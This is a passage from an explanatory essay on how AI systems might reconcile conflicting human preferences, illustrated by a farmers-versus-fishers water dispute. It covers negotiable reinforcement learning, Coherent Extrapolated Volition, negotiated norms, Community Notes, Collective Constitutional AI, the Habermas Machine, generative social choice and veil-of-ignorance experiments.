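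Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lets the ratio change. He considers two parties who build a machine together, knowing that their beliefs differ. He proves that if the machine's policy is Pareto-efficient, it must evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine has since observed. If August is dry, the equal weights of the farmers and fishers become 0.8 and 0.2. When the parties share beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's sum.

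In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure the tint will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, and Critch shows that no machine with fixed weights can do as well for both.

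The plan is a bet, and the agreement on it is spurious unanimity. Whatever the true chance of red, Alice and Bob will have a total of 30 if they bet and 40 if they share. To want the bet, Alice would need to believe the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob would need to believe it is below one third, so no single belief could make both of them want it. Critch's theorem is persuasive about what two parties would sign if each trusts its own forecast, but it is a weaker guide to what would be good for them.

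The effect also compounds, so after three observations like the dry August, the weights are 64 to 1. The fishers would then have lost nearly all their say over the water because they were bad at predicting rain, even though they need the water as much as before. They would surely ask to renegotiate, and the policy would stay in place only if they couldn't.

Critch acknowledges that the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights, because a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-efficient. He also acknowledges that his result doesn't guarantee that both will do better than they would without a deal, and that they may lie about their beliefs, utilities or fallbacks. He assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees, which by Aumann's theorem can happen only if they started from different priors.

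### Acting only where wishes agree

All these methods begin with what people want now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent system instead work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer.

In a simple case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. This resembles Railton's fully informed adviser, but Yudkowsky would extrapolate everyone's wishes at once, including how people would influence one another, because people do not form their wishes alone.

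Where the extrapolated wishes agree, the system acts on them. A strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent, so Yudkowsky does not mean a majority vote. Where people's future choices are too hard to predict, the system leaves their options open and waits for them to decide. It needs more agreement to steer people towards something specific than to keep them away from a specific danger. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, that may be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the world's cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the system should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing.

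Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky added second thoughts to the essay. He worried that if the first system had to compromise on everything, people might never agree enough to replace it with a better one. He came to see the extrapolation as a way of asking people what kind of system they want, and moved most of the rules about agreement into a description of what they might choose.

The proposal depends on how far informed people's wishes would converge, and the arguments on that question give little reason to expect much agreement about ultimate values. Yudkowsky answers that the system need not act where wishes don't converge. That works well for questions that can wait, but less well for the August water, because leaving the sluice alone is also a decision. When people have conflicting interests, doing nothing favours whoever has the better fallback. If the dam leaks into the farmers'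 fields, for example, a system that waits for agreement gives the farmers 40 units and the fishers none.

Habermas treats a simulated discourse as a hypothesis that the people concerned still have to confirm. Yudkowsky accepts something similar between human beings. He says that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that answer, because people are too ready to meddle in others' lives in the name of helping them. He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions, since it could do great harm by granting a mistaken wish. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. That would guard against disaster, but it would give the fishers no way to object to a particular decision about their river.

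### Norms that people negotiate

Several philosophers and AI researchers have concluded that an AI system should follow norms that people agree on, instead of maximising a combination of their preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these norms should suit the system's social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate them. A system that runs the valley's sluice would follow the standards of a good sluice-keeper. It might publish its readings, give notice before closing the gate and keep to the agreed timetable. People can accept such standards even if they want different amounts of water.

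Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling defend a related view in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that it is not enough for a system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because what it does must also be justifiable to the other people it affects. They propose that systems follow principles that come from a fair process. That would rule out setting the August timetable by whichever answer won the most comparisons, because a higher score from the reward model would not justify the result to the 51 residents who prefer A.

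This approach handles conflicts of interest better than the others, which treat them as noise, ignorance or poor forecasting. But it has the familiar problems of bargaining. Somebody has to decide who has a stake, and stronger parties can hold out for norms that suit them. An agreed norm will also leave gaps. For example, a rule to send water first to whatever would die without it gives no guidance when the hay and the salmon are both dying.

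People can't negotiate every new case a system encounters. In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Sydney Levine and colleagues suggest that a system could estimate what the parties would have agreed to, using quick rules where they are good enough and more careful reasoning elsewhere. This seems sensible for small, easily reversed decisions, such as opening the sluice an hour early after a storm. The fishers could complain the next day, which would help correct the estimate. For a decision that might end the salmon run, estimating what the fishers would have accepted is a poor substitute for asking them.

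## Collective decision procedures that look for common ground

A million people can't meet in one hall the way sixty-five households can, so designers have built procedures that collect people's views and pick out statements that opposing sides both support. Suppose the farmers and the fishers in one of these procedures both endorse the sentence "The river should serve the whole valley." They may have discovered a shared interest, or each group may have given something up to get this wording. The sentence may also be so vague that it commits neither group to anything, and the quarrel will start again as soon as someone asks what it means for August.

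### Notes that both camps find helpful

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Contributors write short notes to go under posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. If the company simply counted the ratings, the larger political camp could publish any note it liked.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the company's solution, a formula that predicts how each contributor will rate each note:

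predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The global mean *μ* reflects how generous raters are overall, and the rater term *i*ᵤ reflects how generous this rater is. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are numbers that represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when both lean the same way. The note term *i*ₙ is the helpfulness that viewpoint and generosity don't account for. In the 2022 version, a note needed an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 to appear under a post.

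Suppose the valley uses this method for notes on its notice board, where someone has written that the wells are perfectly safe. Ninety farmers and ten fishers rate two notes. Let *μ* be 0.35. All the raters are equally generous, so *i*ᵤ is 0. The farmers have a viewpoint of 1 and the fishers have a viewpoint of −1.

| Note | Farmers who find it helpful | Fishers who find it helpful | Viewpoint factor | Note term |
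|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The chemist found both dip and copper in the wells" | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| "The wells are bad, and the fishers' paint is to blame" | 90 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The formula gives 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.80 for both groups on the first note. On the second, it gives 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.45 = 1 for the farmers and 0.35 + 0.20 − 0.45 = 0.10 for the fishers. The second note has more helpful ratings, 91 compared with 80, but only the first passes the threshold.

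The real software estimates these numbers from the ratings. It penalises large rater and note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors, so it attributes as much of the variation in ratings as it can to viewpoint. It uses no labels for who is on the left or the right. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that a "viewpoint" is whatever best accounts for the differences in how people vote.

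Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested the notes in surveys of its users. In the December 2021 survey, people who saw a note chosen by this kind of method were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by an earlier rule, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be favourable, the figure was 22 per cent. In the next survey, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were only 26 per cent less likely to agree. Nearly 80 per cent of Democrats but slightly under half of Republicans found these notes helpful, so even a bridging method can choose notes that one party finds much more helpful than the other does.

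Support from both camps is good evidence that a note is not mere propaganda, but much weaker evidence of a generalisable interest. Someone who rates a note helpful hasn't accepted a rule that will burden him. Two camps can also agree at a third party's expense. The farmers and the fishers might all support a proposal that the miller pay for the dam, and the formula would give it a high score. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still describes each person's viewpoint with a single number, though it expects to add more as its data grow. So if someone's concerns lie outside the main conflict, the method doesn't require the consent of any camp that shares them.

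The 2022 version also ignored raters whose early ratings matched the software's provisional verdicts less than 66 per cent of the time. This and other filters removed about half the raters. Such filtering may be sensible protection against vandals, but a test of shared interests can't leave out the people who disagree. The method seems best suited to its original purpose, finding statements of fact that people will accept from the other side.

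### A constitution by vote

An older tool called Polis works in a similar way for policy. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, but they can't reply. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. Activists and officials in Taiwan used it in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber.

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Engineers then trained a model to follow the statements with the highest *group-aware consensus*, calculated by multiplying together the proportions of each opinion group that agreed with a statement.

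There were two opinion groups. Suppose one was twice as large as the other, and a statement had the support of everyone in the larger group but only half of the smaller one. About 83 per cent of participants would support it, but its score would be 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the support of at least 72.3 per cent of each group.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the result as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is a little unfair, since a majority of all the participants was not enough to adopt a rule. But a rule could be adopted if a quarter of one group objected and the other group supported it unanimously, or if about one person in seven objected in both groups, and nobody had to answer those objections.

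The organisers made several choices that shaped the outcome. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, supplied 21 statements to start the voting, and removed proposals they thought training couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, though they acknowledge there was no correct figure.

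One rule in the public's constitution tells the AI to provide information in "the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner". Few people would reject that rule, but it doesn't help when honesty and kindness conflict. Still, the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well at language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic took a principle about respect for disability rights from this work into the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Other researchers moved on to systems in which a language model writes the statements, so people no longer have to choose among existing ones.

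### The Habermas Machine

The best-known of these systems comes from Google DeepMind, which named it after Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British residents, usually in groups of five. It works as a loop:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
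2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the drafts that people will see.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner.
6. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants vote again.

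The voting rule is the *Schulze method*, which compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If the majorities form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule compares the strongest chains of victories between each pair of drafts. Adding near-copies of a draft can't split its vote.

The Schulze method does no more to find common ground than an ordinary majority vote. In the example of the 100 residents and the August water, "fields first" beat both other answers by 51 to 49, so the method would choose it even though 49 people ranked it last. To find common ground, the language model has to draft a statement that the 49 and at least two of the 51 prefer to "fields first".

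The drafting seems to have worked quite well in the experiments, which had 5,734 participants. In 75 groups, one member, who had some training but wasn't a professional, acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group liked. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statements to the first ones about two thirds of the time. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones.

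Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement within each group as the percentage on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other. This measure rose by about eight points. In groups of five where everyone takes a side, one person switching to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so one such switch in every five groups would produce an average rise of eight.

Endorsing a group statement does not necessarily mean that participants found a shared interest. After 60 per cent of rounds, participants said their view had not changed, but after two thirds of rounds they said the group's statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. This suggests that the machine's statements often succeeded because they expressed what people already thought more clearly. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that someone may endorse a statement because it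 describes the disagreement fairly, even if she doesn't agree with all of it.

### Whether people have to argue with each other

Participants in these experiments never spoke to one another. Palomo Hernández (2025) objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design confines people to a private space, where they only produce and rate opinions. He adds that the design overvalues agreement and lets a language model propose the questions, which the researchers then vet.

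The objection is strong by Habermas's own test. When people in the valley disputed who should get the August water, the farmers asked whether the fishers needed this catch or just an income, and the fishers had to answer. In the machine's procedure, a farmer can criticise a draft but can't question a fisher, and no fisher has to give him a reason.

The experiments can't show that this omission is harmless. Tessler and colleagues included 75 groups without a mediator, and agreement in them did not rise. But the members only read and rated one another's written opinions and couldn't ask questions or reply to objections, so the study compares mediation with reading, not with argument. In rounds where the human mediator's statement won, views converged in much the same way, which suggests that any good mediator may have this effect.

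Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) questions what kind of agreement the machine produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas doesn't say organisers should steer a discussion towards consensus. People who argue seriously have to assume that they could agree, but that assumption is no reason to search for whatever text they will endorse. This seems right, because a system that maximises approval makes no distinction between a sentence that settles the issue and one that avoids it.

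Participants may also have trusted the machine for the wrong reasons. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suspect that the system seemed objective to people who misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) concede that private mediation may do little to build trust or empathy, but argue that it protects people from social pressure. That protection would have helped the French deputies of 1789 who voted against their convictions out of fear. They also warn that the second model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English. A fisher who was misunderstood in a meeting could say so, and the paper suggests giving participants a similar chance by letting them see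 and correct the model's predictions.

The main replication so far is by the same team, which recruited 200 people representative of the British population for three weekly online sessions. Agreement rose as before. The share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison went from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. Face-to-face discussion in New Haven also changed opinions least on the issue people already knew well.

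Designers now want to include far more people. The 2026 essay describes how 1,000 residents might meet at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all the clusters. Residents could check each step, but a view held by one person at every table might disappear in the first round, even though 100 people held it. The essay also warns that machine-written statements meant to win everyone's endorsement in a large group may be short and bland.

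*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning for another round take more attention than most people can spare. This saves people time by taking them out of the discussion. Like the findings of Habermas's advocate, the representatives' agreement is only a hypothesis until the people themselves confirm it.

### Several statements instead of one

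If people really disagree, a single statement either blurs their positions or leaves some out. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) instead proposes a method for producing a short list of statements that represents everyone. In its case study, a language model reduced the written opinions of 100 people to five statements.

The method guarantees *balanced justified representation*. Each statement on the list represents an equal share of the people, here 20. Whenever 20 or more people would all give some other statement at least a certain score, at least one of them is represented by a statement they score at least that high.

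With 65 households and five statements in the valley, each statement would stand for 13 households. Suppose all 25 fishing households would strongly support "In a dry year, leave enough water for the salmon." If 13 of them got statements they supported less strongly, the list would violate the guarantee. At most 12 can get such statements, which leaves at least 13 with a statement they strongly support, so the farmers can't use their larger numbers to fill the whole list.

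A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), explains why the equal shares matter. Without them, a list could contain one statement for a proposal's supporters and one for its opponents, even if nearly everyone was on the same side.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation. But the proof assumes that the language model can predict people's scores and write the best statement for any group, so in practice the guarantee depends on how well the model does both. The method also doesn't guarantee agreement. The list fairly describes a disagreement, which would help the valley decide who needs to take part in the bargaining.

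### Choosing a rule before knowing who gains

People who can't agree on a division may still agree on a rule for dividing. Rawls proposed that they choose principles of justice behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they will occupy in society. He expected them to protect the worst-off, whereas Harsanyi expected them to maximise total utility.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil of ignorance with 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, and some positions in the group were much richer than others. The other three players were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants thought they were people. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant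 helping those who already had the most. Some knew their own position when they chose and others didn't.

In the second study, with 890 participants, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. Afterwards, the researchers gave everyone a new position and asked them to choose again. Among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose by it, 66 per cent of the veiled group stuck with their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness predicted their choice far better than their attitude to risk did.

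The effect disappeared in the fifth study, which labelled the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B". That study was small, but it suggests that the words "most disadvantaged" partly caused the effect. The researchers told PsyPost (2023) that they had tested only one harvesting scenario and that results might differ across cultures.

The experiments support the modest idea that people who settle the terms before they know who will gain are more likely to choose terms they can accept later. Even a strong effect would not amount to a consensus, because each person chose alone between two rules that someone else had written, and some people behind the veil still chose to maximise the total.

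### Facts, then interests, then terms

Habermas's theory and the theory of bargaining suggest roughly the same order for the valley. People should first establish the facts, because the chemist's report will settle some disputes. Next they should argue about whether they share an interest, while they can still concede a point without losing any water. Finally, they should bargain or vote over what remains, under terms that everyone could accept.

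Tessler and colleagues give their machine a similar role in their 2026 essay. They see common ground as preparation for voting or negotiation, and would leave the details of high-stakes agreements to existing negotiation methods. On this view, a statement such as "We agree about the wells but not about August" would be a success.

Some facts, however, should come only after the parties have agreed. The farmers and the fishers need to know what sheep dip does before they make a rule about it, but they should agree how to share the flood repairs before they learn from a forecast which bank will flood.

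People who expect to bargain later may not argue candidly. The 2026 essay acknowledges that the machine relies on people stating their opinions sincerely, and that nobody knows whether they would if real decisions depended on the result.

Someone also has to decide when to stop arguing, and in the systems tested so far, the designers made that decision. The Habermas Machine experiments ended after one round of criticism, whether or not the participants had more to say. That is harmless in an experiment, but the timing can determine who wins a real dispute.

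If moving on requires everyone's consent, whoever gains from delay can keep the argument going. The farmers gain while the dam leaks and the sluice stays shut. Delay can also last a long time. The public consultation that the 2026 essay praises led to fairer rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, but it took 20 years. If either group can end the argument whenever it likes, the stronger one will do so at once and start bargaining. A chairman could decide when to stop, but both sides would then compete to choose the chairman. A fixed date avoids these problems, though a group that expects to do well in the bargaining can wait for it.

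The valley could reduce these temptations by changing how it divides the water during negotiations. An equal interim division would probably become permanent, since neither group would accept less than the 50 units it was already getting. Instead, each group could get 40 units, counting whatever leaks into the farmers' fields, while the sluice-keeper holds back the other 20 until they agree. Neither group would then gain by stalling, and both would have a reason to reach an agreement.

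This arrangement isn't neutral, because it rules out any deal that gives either group more than 60 units. The two groups would therefore have to agree on it well before August, along with a date for ending the argument. They should also let anyone affected, including the miller and the households that neither farm nor fish, reopen it by bringing a new fact or proposing a rule nobody has considered.
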